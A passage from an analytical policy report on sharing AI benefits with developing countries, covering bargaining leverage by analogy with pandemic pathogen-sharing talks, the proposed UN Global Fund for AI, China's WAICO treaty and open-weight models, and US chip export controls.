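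This leverage fades as the pathogen spreads to more countries. Suppose that one sample is enough to make a vaccine, and that each country with the pathogen independently has a 90% chance of refusing to share it without benefits. The chance that all of them refuse is 81% with two countries, 35% with ten, and 0.3% with 54, the number of African states. An agreement between the countries could raise these chances, but a disease that spreads quickly still weakens the position of the country that found it first.

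A genetic sequence is even harder to withhold, because one upload can supply every company in the world. Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), an advocacy group, therefore argues that negotiators should not make benefits depend on access to samples. Companies will often be able to get the sequence elsewhere and will then have little reason to sign a contract with WHO. KEI wants governments to require such a contract from any company seeking to register or sell a pandemic product.

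Pakistan, speaking for its region, answered this objection at the November talks by arguing that "availability somewhere" differs from timely, lawful and traceable access (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). A large company might well pay for legal certainty and reliable supply. But countries would have a weaker claim than if they alone held a virus, and would probably get a lower price. KEI's proposal would bind more companies, but it relies on governments with large drug markets, and most of those governments are not the intended recipients.

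Withholding a pathogen also endangers the country that withholds it, since its own people may need the vaccine first. The threat to withhold it works because an outbreak can also reach the countries that buy the vaccine. A rich country does not face a similar danger when a poor one goes without AI.

### Whether recipients have anything similar in AI

Wiaterek and Snoeij think that some developing countries have bargaining power. They point to India, which they describe as the largest open market for technology companies and the second-largest market for OpenAI. India might use that position to demand access to frontier systems and the means to develop its own, though they do not show that it has won such terms. They also call for research into where else developing countries have bargaining power and what regional alliances could achieve.

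The opposing view is that these assets are spread across too many countries, or are too easy to replace, for anyone to use them. Which view is right depends on the asset.

Data has the same weakness as genetic sequences. AI companies can train on text that is already public, and a copy of a dataset is as useful as the original. If ten countries share a language, a company may need a deal with only one of them. Unpublished data, such as hospital records or recordings of rare languages, gives its holders more bargaining power. Under the federated model, they could keep that power by letting a developer run its software where the data is stored and take away only the results. This would protect them only partly in AI training, because the trained model is itself a result and may retain much of what it learned from the data. It is also unclear whether any one country's data is valuable enough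 for a frontier developer to make a large concession in return.

A single defector does far less damage to a coalition that withholds market access than to one that withholds data. Suppose ten countries agree to admit only AI companies that contribute to a common fund, and a company could earn $20 million a year in each. If one country admits the company anyway, the company still loses $180 million a year by refusing to contribute.

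The size of the profits limits what such a coalition can demand. A company would not pay more than the $200 million it could earn in those ten countries. The poorest countries need the most help but offer the smallest profits. Their people would also lose a useful service if the company left. India could make this threat much more credibly than Malawi could.

Minerals can give a country real power when it dominates production. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, but cobalt matters far more to batteries than to AI chips. A chip also sells for so much more than the metal in it that its maker could pay a higher price and look for other suppliers. China's restrictions on rare earth exports in 2025 showed how much pressure a dominant supplier can exert, but China is a frontier AI state, so its example doesn't show that the countries meant to receive benefits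 have similar power.

A government that can supply energy has more leverage over a company after the company has built a data centre than before. At first the company can choose among many countries with land and cheap power. Once it has built, the host can threaten to raise taxes or demand free computing time for local researchers. A company that foresees this will ask for guarantees or build elsewhere, so a host would do better to write a share of computing time into the original contract. Many low-income countries cannot offer such a deal because their own people lack reliable electricity.

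Talent is the hardest asset for a government to use. Engineers can emigrate or work remotely for foreign companies, and a government that tried to stop them would harm its own citizens. A large skilled workforce may still attract investment, as India's does, but that doesn't enable the government to withhold the workforce.

Dispersion is therefore a strong objection for data and talent, but a weaker one for markets. Coalitions can reduce the problem, but the pandemic talks show how hard they are to hold together. Ravelo (2024) reports in *Are pandemic treaty negotiations dividing the Africa group?* that a few African countries sided with the EU on PABS before the treaty was complete, and that some observers feared the split would weaken the Africa group's bargaining position.

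Many recipient countries may get more leverage from the rivalry between the United States and China than from anything they own. Each power wants partners and customers, so a government can ask one to improve on the other's offer. This works only if both offers are real and the country can safely refuse one of them, which may not be true of a government that depends on a single donor for HIV drugs. Countries also gain from bargaining separately this way, and a government that has won good terms from one power has less reason to insist on a common institution.

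## The Global Fund for AI proposed at the United Nations

Governments discussing AI at the United Nations have not yet reached the stage of the pandemic talks, where negotiators are arguing over what companies and governments must hand over. Since 2024 they have set up a scientific panel and a yearly forum, but not the Global Fund for AI that the UN's advisers recommended at the same time.

### Two resolutions without a vote

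The UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, adopted its first two resolutions on AI in 2024. The United States led the March resolution, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for development. Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, counts more than 120 co-sponsors and notes that the resolution required human rights protections throughout the life of an AI system. China led the July resolution, on capacity building (the training, infrastructure and institutional support that let a country use or make a technology). The Assembly adopted both without a vote.

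This kind of consensus means only that no government asked for a vote. Assembly resolutions are recommendations on most subjects other than the UN's own budget, and neither text obliged anyone to give money, chips or access to models. Still, each power let the other's resolution pass, and both accepted that the UN was a proper place to discuss poorer countries' access to AI. The United States has since largely withdrawn that acceptance, and the resolutions gave other countries no way to hold it to its earlier position.

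### From a recommendation to a request for options

In its September 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence examined seven AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the principles adopted by the G20 group of large economies. Seven rich countries had joined all seven initiatives, while 118 countries, including 48 of the 54 in Africa, had joined none.

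To bring the others in, the advisers recommended a scientific panel to report every year on AI's capabilities and risks, a policy dialogue to meet twice a year, and a fund. According to GZERO Media's *The UN unveils plan for AI*, the fund would collect donations from public and private groups and spend them in the countries with the least money for AI, to "put a floor under the AI divide". It was meant to give every region enough capacity to adapt models to local needs and join international projects. The advisers served in a personal capacity, so their report did not commit any government.

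Later that month governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation, and committed to creating the panel and the dialogue. For funding, however, they only asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the advisers' proposal into account, according to the UN's *Objective 5.9*. The UN now lists the financing commitment as completed because Guterres submitted a report.

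Governments agreed on this cautious wording while Joe Biden was still the American president, so the Trump administration's hostility to UN work on AI cannot be the reason for it.

### What the fund would buy

Guterres's report, which the UN (2025) published that July, sorts countries into five tiers. A tier 0 country typically has no working AI strategy, little usable data, and unreliable electricity and internet. A tier 1 country has a strategy, some computing power in universities or government institutions, and pilot projects in fields such as health and farming. Tier 4 countries develop their own large models. In 2024, 59% of UN members and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

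With an initial $1 billion to $3 billion, the fund would help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 within two to four years. Each country would get a minimum level of skills, computing power, data and reusable models, along with a national strategy and links to AI projects abroad.

The report gives no cost per country. The UN classes 92 members as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small island states, and dividing $3 billion equally among them would give each about $33 million. A government that spent a quarter of its share on Nvidia's most expensive chips, at $40,000 each, could buy about 200. That is more than the 150 or so that Manouan and colleagues found in the research systems of five African countries combined, though the government would also have to house and power them. Two hundred chips are far too few to affect the balance between the United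 States and China.

A steering committee of donors, UN agencies, representatives of the recipients and other interested groups would run the fund. Independent technical panels would assess proposals, and an advisory group would hear from smaller donors and civil society. The report does not say how many seats each side would have or whether donors could block a grant, and similar questions divided governments over the seabed.

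Guterres suggests borrowing from the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002 and ties its payments to results. Tying payments to results may work less well for AI, because a health programme can count the patients it treats, while a government can publish a strategy or train a thousand officials without using AI any better. For example, according to the report, over 87% of graduates of a German course for policymakers "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". This is hard to take literally, since no single official implements a national strategy.

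The fund would also close once it had met its goals. Guterres expects countries in tier 1 to qualify more easily for development loans. Yet his report says that such countries find it extremely hard to borrow from private investors, and that skills need constant updating. Some countries could lose their grants before they can afford to replace their first chips.

The fund could use its money to test AI systems in underrepresented languages. A November 2026 brief from the UN's new scientific panel, described in the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, found that AI systems perform much worse in many of these languages, and that users can get round safety protections more easily in some of them. Test questions written with native speakers would let a country check a model before putting it in schools or clinics. Such tests probably cost little compared with a data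 centre, and they would help everyone who speaks the language.

### Where the money would come from

All contributions would be voluntary. Guterres expects governments and philanthropists to provide most of the money and lists several ways to supplement it.

One funding proposal is for large technology platforms to donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of their transactions. Raising $3 billion would take $30 trillion of transactions at the lower rate or $6 trillion at the higher one. The report says shareholders would hardly notice. But at the higher rate, a platform whose profit is 1% of the value it handles would give up 5% of that profit, while a competitor that didn't donate would give up nothing.

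The report's precedent for the fund is a charge on airline tickets that supports Unitaid, a global health agency. The charge has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006, or roughly $130 million a year. At that pace, an AI fund would need more than 20 years to reach $3 billion. Countries such as France collect the charge as a tax, whereas a technology company could stop donating at any time.

Another option is to issue bonds backed by donors' binding pledges, as Gavi does for vaccines. The report recommends this for data centres, which need a lot of money upfront. It is an odd way to fund chips, because donors could still be paying for them long after they were obsolete. Bonds also only bring forward money that donors have already promised, so they can't make up for a lack of pledges.

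Creditor governments could instead cancel debts if the debtor spent the same amount on AI. A country excused from a $20 million repayment would spend $20 million on computing and training. This gives the country new resources only if it would otherwise have made the repayment. The creditor would also, in effect, be making the country spend the money on AI rather than on things like clinics.

Two further proposals need much less money. Donors could meet every quarter to compare plans and avoid paying for the same thing twice. The UN could match countries with companies willing to offer computing credits or courses at cost or below the market rate. In return, the companies would get "access to emerging markets and talent pools". This exchange is close to what Wiaterek and Snoeij mean when they call sharing a polite word for dependency.

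### The bodies that governments did create

In August 2025 the Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, again by consensus. The United States could have demanded a vote on the AI resolution but let it pass. According to the UN's account of the meeting, it did demand a vote that morning on another text, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and was the only country to oppose it.

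The United States took a different position in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members. The American delegate asked for a recorded vote and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because of a Russian nominee's links to state institutions. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, the Inquirer reports. China's delegate urged the panel to treat capacity building as a "core issue".

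The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026), the panel presented a preliminary report on the opening day, warning that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities.

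Before the meeting, the Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, had proposed a more ambitious plan in its *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026). Governments would agree on a framework for access to AI infrastructure, with shared computing, datasets in many languages, and a voluntary trust fund or system of credits. The Dialogue instead ended with a summary by its two chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the chairs found agreement that sustained investment was "essential" and that countries needed capacity as well as access. The summary does not require anyone to make that investment. The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its chairs should then work towards common understandings on priorities, according to the Center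 on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

A network of national centres for AI capacity building, one of the advisers' more practical ideas, also held its founding ceremony in Geneva on 5 July. Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026) reports that the network's members come from 19 countries and organisations, and that a centre at Fudan helped to lead the preparations with institutions from Senegal, India and elsewhere. Brazil, Germany, Kenya and the African Union were among those represented at the signing. Fudan also says its centre led the planning of the temporary secretariat and the drafting of detailed rules. Fudan has an interest in stressing its own part, but if this is right, a Chinese institution has had an early influence on how the network runs. The network plans shared courses and wider use of open computing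 and data. Its members can contribute staff and facilities they already have, so it could start without a central fund.

### No known pledges by December 2026

Guterres has announced the next step towards the fund several times. After submitting his report, he said he would "soon begin consultations" with governments and possible donors, according to the UN. In New Delhi in February 2026, he named a target of $3 billion, which he described as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (UN India, *India AI Impact Summit*). In Shanghai on 17 July, he said he would "soon put forward recommendations" for the fund, according to the UN's transcript.

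By early December there was no public sign of those recommendations, a pledge from any government or company, or a legal instrument creating the fund. The lack of a legal instrument is probably a smaller problem than the lack of pledges. The UN already runs pooled trust funds, and the annual report of one that pays for digital cooperation includes plans to support the panel and the Dialogue (DCF, 2026). Officials could adapt this kind of arrangement fairly quickly if donors came forward.

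Guterres, the fund's main advocate, finishes his term on 31 December. He used his last address to the General Assembly, on 22 September, to call for regulation of AI, according to *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (Slodkowski, 2026). The next Secretary-General will inherit a target and a list of options, and could drop the fund without breaking a promise to any donor.

### Why nobody has paid

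The panel and the Dialogue cost very little compared with $3 billion. The panel's members serve in a personal capacity, Spain offered to host their first in-person meeting, and the Dialogue is a two-day conference. A majority of the Assembly can also appoint a panel's members over American objections, as it did in February, but it cannot make a government donate to a voluntary fund. Fearon's theory would predict this order of events, since states settle quickly when an agreement requires little of them.

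American opposition has hardened since then. In September 2026 President Trump told the Assembly that his government would have nothing to do with any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports. Both men objected to control over AI, and a fund for training and datasets would not control it. Still, the administration is unlikely to pay for a UN fund, because it had already called a purely advisory panel an overreach.

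This leaves a large funding gap, because the United States has been the biggest donor to the health fund that Guterres takes as his model and is home to many of the technology companies he hopes will contribute. That gap does not explain why the other 117 governments have not started without the United States. Just 30 of them could raise $1 billion by paying an average of about $33 million each.

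China has also offered the fund no money, as far as the public record shows. It led one of the 2024 resolutions, voted for the panel and nominated a centre for the network, but these steps cost little and support UN capacity building in general. The month Guterres promised his recommendations in Shanghai, China launched its own organisation for AI cooperation, with 29 signatory countries by Mills's count. A government that can gain partners and credit through a body it leads has less reason to fund one where it would be one of many donors.

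European donors have acted similarly. In February 2025, France, Google, Salesforce and several philanthropic groups backed Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI projects, with an initial $400 million. It hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years, according to Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025). That is close to the UN's target, so a general lack of interest in paying for AI as a public good does not explain the UN fund's trouble. Speaking for the European Union when the Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue, Denmark said that these would themselves build members' capacity through "shared knowledge, common understanding and pooled experiences". That would cost much less than the kind of capacity building in Guterres's report.

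Free-riding is only part of why the fund is empty. France and China have put effort into other bodies that give them more influence, which suggests that control also matters a good deal. Worry about a rival's gains probably matters less here than in a deal over frontier technology, because the fund would buy little that rivals could use against each other.

The UN's financial crisis adds to the fund's difficulties but is not their main cause. The $3 billion target is not far below the UN's entire regular budget of about $3.7 billion in 2025, but the fund would not draw on that budget. The crisis hurts the fund mainly by leaving few people to organise it and by making donors doubt that the UN could run it. Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN’s AI modalities resolution count* notes that the UN's digital office has secured only a handful of posts and depends heavily on voluntary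 contributions. It also warns that any new fund must guard against conflicts of interest, which could easily arise if companies that sell AI helped decide what poor countries should buy.

Donors can also reasonably ask whether the world needs another fund. Guterres's report lists duplicated administration and competition between funds among the risks. An African summit in 2025 resolved to create a $60 billion AI fund for the continent. In October 2026 the African Development Bank and the UN's development agency were starting to carry out their "AI 10 Billion Initiative" after launching it, according to UNDP (2026).

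The report responds that several of the schemes were announced without a clear source of funding. Even if the $60 billion fund reached every African country, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing from the schemes announced so far. This is a good argument for a fund aimed at those 48 states, but a weaker one for a fund covering all 92. Where the only problem is that donors overlap, regular meetings between them would cost less than a new fund.

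Developing countries have pressed harder for a say in AI governance than for this fund. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's September 2026 debate, up from five in 2022. At the Security Council, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, said that developing countries must be more than "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". She also objected to their receiving standards they had little part in writing, as Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reports.

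The Group of 77 and China, a coalition of developing countries, had asked for both when the Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue. It said its flexibility in the talks did not mean giving up on "robust capacity-building". The UN has since given these countries seats on the panel and a place at the yearly Dialogue, which is real progress for the 118 that had been part of no earlier initiative. They have enough votes to keep those bodies going, but a computing centre in Malawi or Nepal still depends on a donor who wants to pay for it.

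## China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025. Less than a year later, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. WAICO is the first intergovernmental body for AI cooperation with a treaty of its own. The Global Partnership on AI, an older group linked to the OECD, has no treaty. The Council of Europe's AI convention is a treaty, but it sets human rights rules and does not create an organisation to help poorer countries.

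### From an initiative to a treaty

WAICO grew out of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping proposed in 2023. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, highlights two of the initiative's principles in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. One is that states should respect each other's sovereignty over the use of AI. The other is that they should develop AI as a global public good, under the UN, to narrow the gap between countries.

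Li announced the planned organisation at Shanghai's annual World AI Conference (Cao, China Daily, 2025). The conference also released an action plan that calls AI an "international public good that benefits mankind" (Digital Watch, *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Its 13 points cover safety, computing infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development. In *China’s Pivot on Global AI*, Basu (2026) notes that the plan accepts the UN as the "main channel" for global rules, and that the proposal for the new organisation gave few practical details.

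By then China had led a UN resolution on AI capacity building and was gathering partners. China and Zambia chair a group at the UN that promotes this work and has about 80 members, including some UN agencies. Zambia became a founding member of WAICO, but most of the group's members did not.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's initiative, Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports. Guterres's own fund still had no donors, so he could not easily discourage another source of help.

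### What the founding agreement settles

Any state may apply to join WAICO under Article 10 of its founding agreement, according to an article-by-article analysis by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. The agreement sets no criteria for membership, but the Council, the organisation's decision-making body, must approve each application. On paper, then, WAICO is a universal body that the United States could join.

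All members take part in the Council's annual plenary session, and a Secretariat carries out the Council's decisions. The Council must first try to reach consensus. If it can't, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, provided that at least two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, a quorum would be 26, so 18 members, less than half of the membership, could pass a decision.

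Magliveras mentions no veto or extra votes for China. The superpowers have no veto on the nuclear agency's Board either, perhaps for a similar reason. A Council majority can't order China to hand over models or chips, so it poses little threat to China. And if China ends up supplying most of what WAICO offers, it will have plenty of influence without a veto.

The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, whereas the nuclear agency needed 18 and the Pandemic Agreement needs 60. Magliveras warns that an organisation of three members would have a quorum of two and could take decisions with a single vote in favour. One vote would be enough only if the other member present abstained, because one is less than two-thirds of two. But he is right that the low threshold could produce a global organisation with hardly any members.

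Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported on 9 November that China was the first country to ratify the agreement. By then WAICO had 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify China, the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026) reports. A formal acceptance usually counts as a ratification. If this one does, one more country's ratification would bring the agreement into force.

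Members will pay annual contributions, which the Council will set on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's. That scale sorts countries into ten classes, with a further class for the least developed. The Council may also consider a member's level of development and ability to pay. WAICO may earn revenue from its own projects. It can also accept money from outside governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. A Chinese cloud company could therefore, with the Council's approval, help to fund an organisation that advises governments on which AI systems to use.

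The agreement is much less definite about who gets what. Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI and lists its functions, which include capacity building, coordinating rules and technical standards, and encouraging an open-source ecosystem. WAICO is also meant to match supply with demand among its members. It might, for instance, put a Kenyan hospital that wants software for reading X-rays in touch with a Chinese company that makes it. Unless somebody else covers part of the cost, this is ordinary trade that WAICO has helped arrange.

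### What it leaves open

Magliveras describes no formula for dividing benefits, no inspection of how recipients use them and no penalty for a member that breaks a promise. A member can leave with at least a year's notice but still owes any unpaid contributions. The size of the budget, the powers of the Council's chair and the details of the payment scale are still to be decided.

It is also unclear whether WAICO's standards would be legally binding. Magliveras thinks the organisation could adopt binding principles without negotiating another treaty. If he is right, a two-thirds vote might bind countries that opposed a rule, so governments would have good reason to study the voting procedure before they ratify. If the standards are only advice, members risk little by joining.

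WAICO gives recipient countries a seat and a vote, but in Magliveras's account it does not oblige China, or anyone else, to provide models, chips or training. This is the main gap for countries hoping to receive help, because they have no credible commitment that benefits will follow. The lack of obligations may also explain how 29 governments could agree within a year. Under Fearon's theory, they had little to gain by holding out for better terms, because the terms demanded so little.

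### What China has promised and delivered

Xi made the concrete promises in a speech the day after the signing (Xi 2026, *Full text*). He pledged that over five years China would provide developing countries with 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes. China would also set up centres for applying AI with six groups of countries: BRICS, the African Union, the Arab League, ASEAN in South-East Asia, CELAC in Latin America and the Caribbean, and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization. It would let 30 countries use MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system that uses AI.

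The training amounts to 1,000 places a year, or fewer than eight for each of about 130 developing countries. Xi did not say whether a place means a year of engineering or a few days of lectures, so its value is unclear. MAZU may do more good per dollar, since an early flood warning can help people who have never used a computer. Rivals also have little reason to fear this kind of technology.

China made these promises itself, and they do not depend on membership of WAICO. India, for example, had not joined by August, but it belongs to BRICS and could presumably use that group's centre. A government that wants only the training or the weather warnings may not need to ratify anything.

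WAICO itself had delivered nothing by early November. Its treaty was not yet in force, and China said preparations for full operation were continuing. Some related projects are older, such as the China-BRICS centre, which opened in Shanghai in January 2025. Basu also lists a China-Laos centre meant to help build infrastructure and train specialists. As far as the public record shows, China has not reported how many of the 5,000 places it has filled or named the 30 countries that will get MAZU.

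### Open-weight models as a form of sharing

Anyone can already download the most valuable AI that China shares. Just before the Shanghai conference, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reported in August that it ranked third on the Vals Index, which compares models' test results, behind two of Anthropic's Claude models. The model also cost much less to run than the leading American systems. Chatham House argues that China's bid to lead on AI governance would attract little support without such models.

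A country that builds a service on an open-weight model can adapt the model to local needs and keep using it even if relations with China worsen. But it also needs hardware to run the model. Kimi K3 would take up 1,400 gigabytes if stored compactly, at half a byte per parameter. Holding it would require at least 18 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, not counting the memory needed to process users' questions. At $40,000 a chip, the GPUs would cost about $720,000, and the country would also have to pay for the building, cooling and electricity.

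Most people in poorer countries will therefore use a model this large through someone else's data centre, or choose a smaller one. Open weights still help them, because many companies can host the same model and compete on price. A customer cut off by one host can move to another, which is impossible with a closed model that only its developer offers.

Chinese open models have spread widely. Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) puts their total downloads at more than 10 billion, and Chatham House cites nearly 1 billion for Alibaba's Qwen family, one of the most popular. Xinhua does not explain its count, and automated systems often download the same file many times, so neither figure measures how many people use the models.

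China has commercial and political reasons for this generosity. In *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from the Central European research institute CEIAS, the economist Alicia García Herrero explains that free models let Chinese companies take customers from American rivals and force prices down. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that China has a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology.

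The same strategy may be hard to sustain. If anyone can host a model, its developer can't charge much more than the cost of running it. García Herrero points out that Chinese AI companies have made real technical advances with almost no visible profit. Schaefer adds that larger models cost more to train, which tempts developers to close them and charge for access. Recipients are relying on companies that may not be able to afford to keep releasing open models for long, and the founding agreement encourages open-source work but doesn't require those companies to continue it.

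### Scarce chips and possible limits on downloads

China is in a weaker position to share computing power, because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips. Michigan Public's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) describes American curbs as squeezing China's access to technology. This may help explain why China gives away models more readily than chips. Another copy of Kimi K3 costs China almost nothing, but a chip sent to Africa is one that a Chinese company can't use. Xi's pledges did not specify an amount of computing power.

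The supply of models is also uncertain. Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that Chinese government agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be allowed to download the companies' model weights. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, also writing for DigiChina, says it is unclear whether officials worry more about unsafe AI or about losing valuable know-how.

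Such a rule would not affect models that people abroad have already downloaded, but those models would gradually fall behind. The rule would also be awkward for Xi, who criticised "overstretching the national security concept" in AI in his Shanghai speech, a longstanding Chinese complaint according to Michigan Public. Schaefer reads the same speech, which urged countries to encourage open source, as a sign that China is not ready to abandon open models yet. A shift to closed models would severely test WAICO, because members would depend on Chinese companies' continuing permission, just as users of American models depend on American companies.

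### Who joined and who stayed out

The first 29 signatories included Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kenya and Ethiopia. Eight more countries had joined by early August, according to SESEC. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July. The other three were Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that these 37 members account for nearly half of the world's territory and population. This is generous, since their populations add up to about 40% of the world's, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China.

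None of the 37 signatories belongs to the G7 or the European Union. India and Mexico did not sign, and neither did 41 of Africa's 54 countries, including Nigeria and Egypt. Thailand's leader attended the Shanghai conference, but Thailand did not sign. Magliveras suggests that the EU will stay away because it already has binding AI rules, but that can't be the whole explanation, since nothing in his account of the agreement would require the EU to change them. European governments are probably more reluctant to support an organisation that China leads. India also has less reason to join, because it competes with China for influence among developing countries and has a market large enough to bargain alone.

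Some members have few alternatives. China, Russia, Iran and Venezuela were all among the countries without official access to ChatGPT in early 2025. Others are not choosing sides. Kazakhstan has also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with the AI supply chain. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, explains that the country needs technology from both powers and wants a say in the rules. Kenya, another founder, has been a major non-NATO ally of the United States since 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows that Georgia signed that convention in September 2024. Georgia joined WAICO nearly two years later.

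This double membership makes WAICO less of a bloc than its membership list suggests. It also lets governments play the two powers off against each other, but only while neither Washington nor Beijing makes them choose. Chatham House, citing a private conversation with a Chinese official, reports that Beijing plans to expand the membership greatly. That will be easier if members can still buy American technology.

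### Whose interests it serves

In June, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) described the plan for WAICO as a response to the Global South's call to bridge the digital divide. This account serves China's interests, but many developing countries have in fact been left out of international AI initiatives. The UN's advisers found in 2024 that only six African countries had joined any of the seven initiatives they examined, so at least seven of WAICO's first 13 African members must have belonged to none of them. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the Shanghai conference that no country should remain "only a consumer" of AI. WAICO offers governments like his a vote, but no power over what frontier developers build or whom they serve.

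Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, writes in the institute's collection that, on present evidence, WAICO is mostly a container for AI projects that China was already running with individual countries. The older centres and Xi's separate pledges support this view. It would be less convincing if members began to pool their own money, or if the Council, rather than China, decided which countries received help. Even if Blablová is right, WAICO could be useful, since a small state can approach one office in Shanghai instead of negotiating with several Chinese ministries and companies.

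Other analysts think China mainly wants to spread its own rules and technology. Before WAICO was founded, Basu expected China to use it to build consensus among members and then coordinate their positions at the UN. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, argues that institutions gradually shape international practice by training officials and setting technical standards. He fears WAICO will help make state control of information seem normal. The agreement gives some support to this concern, because it lists coordinating members' governance rules and technical standards among the organisation's functions.

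Members may not simply adopt China's approach. Basu observes that many developing countries are open to state-centred rules but also value human rights safeguards, and that a decade of Chinese and Russian diplomacy on internet governance did not fully win them over. He also wrote in May 2026 that they had not backed the institutions China was proposing. The signatures in July made that judgement out of date, but they do not prove that the signatories share China's views on censorship. Training officials in Shanghai is unlikely to lead Brazil and South Africa, which have active courts and a free press, to copy Chinese information controls.

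WAICO's 38 members also could not win many votes at the UN by themselves, since they make up less than a fifth of the General Assembly. China seems more likely to gain influence through technology. Basu warns that a Chinese language model might suppress content about subjects such as the right to protest wherever people use it. Developers can retrain an open-weight model to remove such limits, but many members lack the skills and computing power to do so. Blablová likewise expects Chinese norms to spread more through models and infrastructure than through documents. If so, China's influence in a country will depend less on whether its government has ratified the agreement than on which models its schools and ministries use, and whether anyone there can test and change them.

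## American AI exports and export controls

The United States has more advanced AI than any other country and has not proposed a global body to share it. US officials decide country by country, and sometimes company by company, who may have American chips and models. The Commerce Department runs both the export controls (rules requiring government permission to send goods, software or technology to other countries) and the campaign to sell American AI abroad.

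### Chip controls and the three tiers

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted China's access to advanced computing chips and the means of making them. It widened the rules a year later, as Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) explains. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, and more chipmaking equipment. One aim, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, was to counter Chinese policies that put commercial advances in AI to military use. The controls meant that American companies would lose sales in order to limit the benefit to China's military, a trade that a state worried about relative gains would be expected to make.

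A ban on sales to China achieves little if a buyer elsewhere can resell the chips or rent them out. In January 2025, days before the Biden administration left office, BIS therefore issued a worldwide rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), the framework sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies in the first tier needed no licences. Officials would normally approve licences for the second tier, which held most countries, and refuse them for the third, which included China. The framework also restricted exports of the trained parameters of certain advanced closed models.

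A buyer in the second tier could import up to about 1,700 top-end chips a year without a licence. The 200 or so that a vulnerable country might buy with its share of the UN's proposed fund would have been well under that limit.

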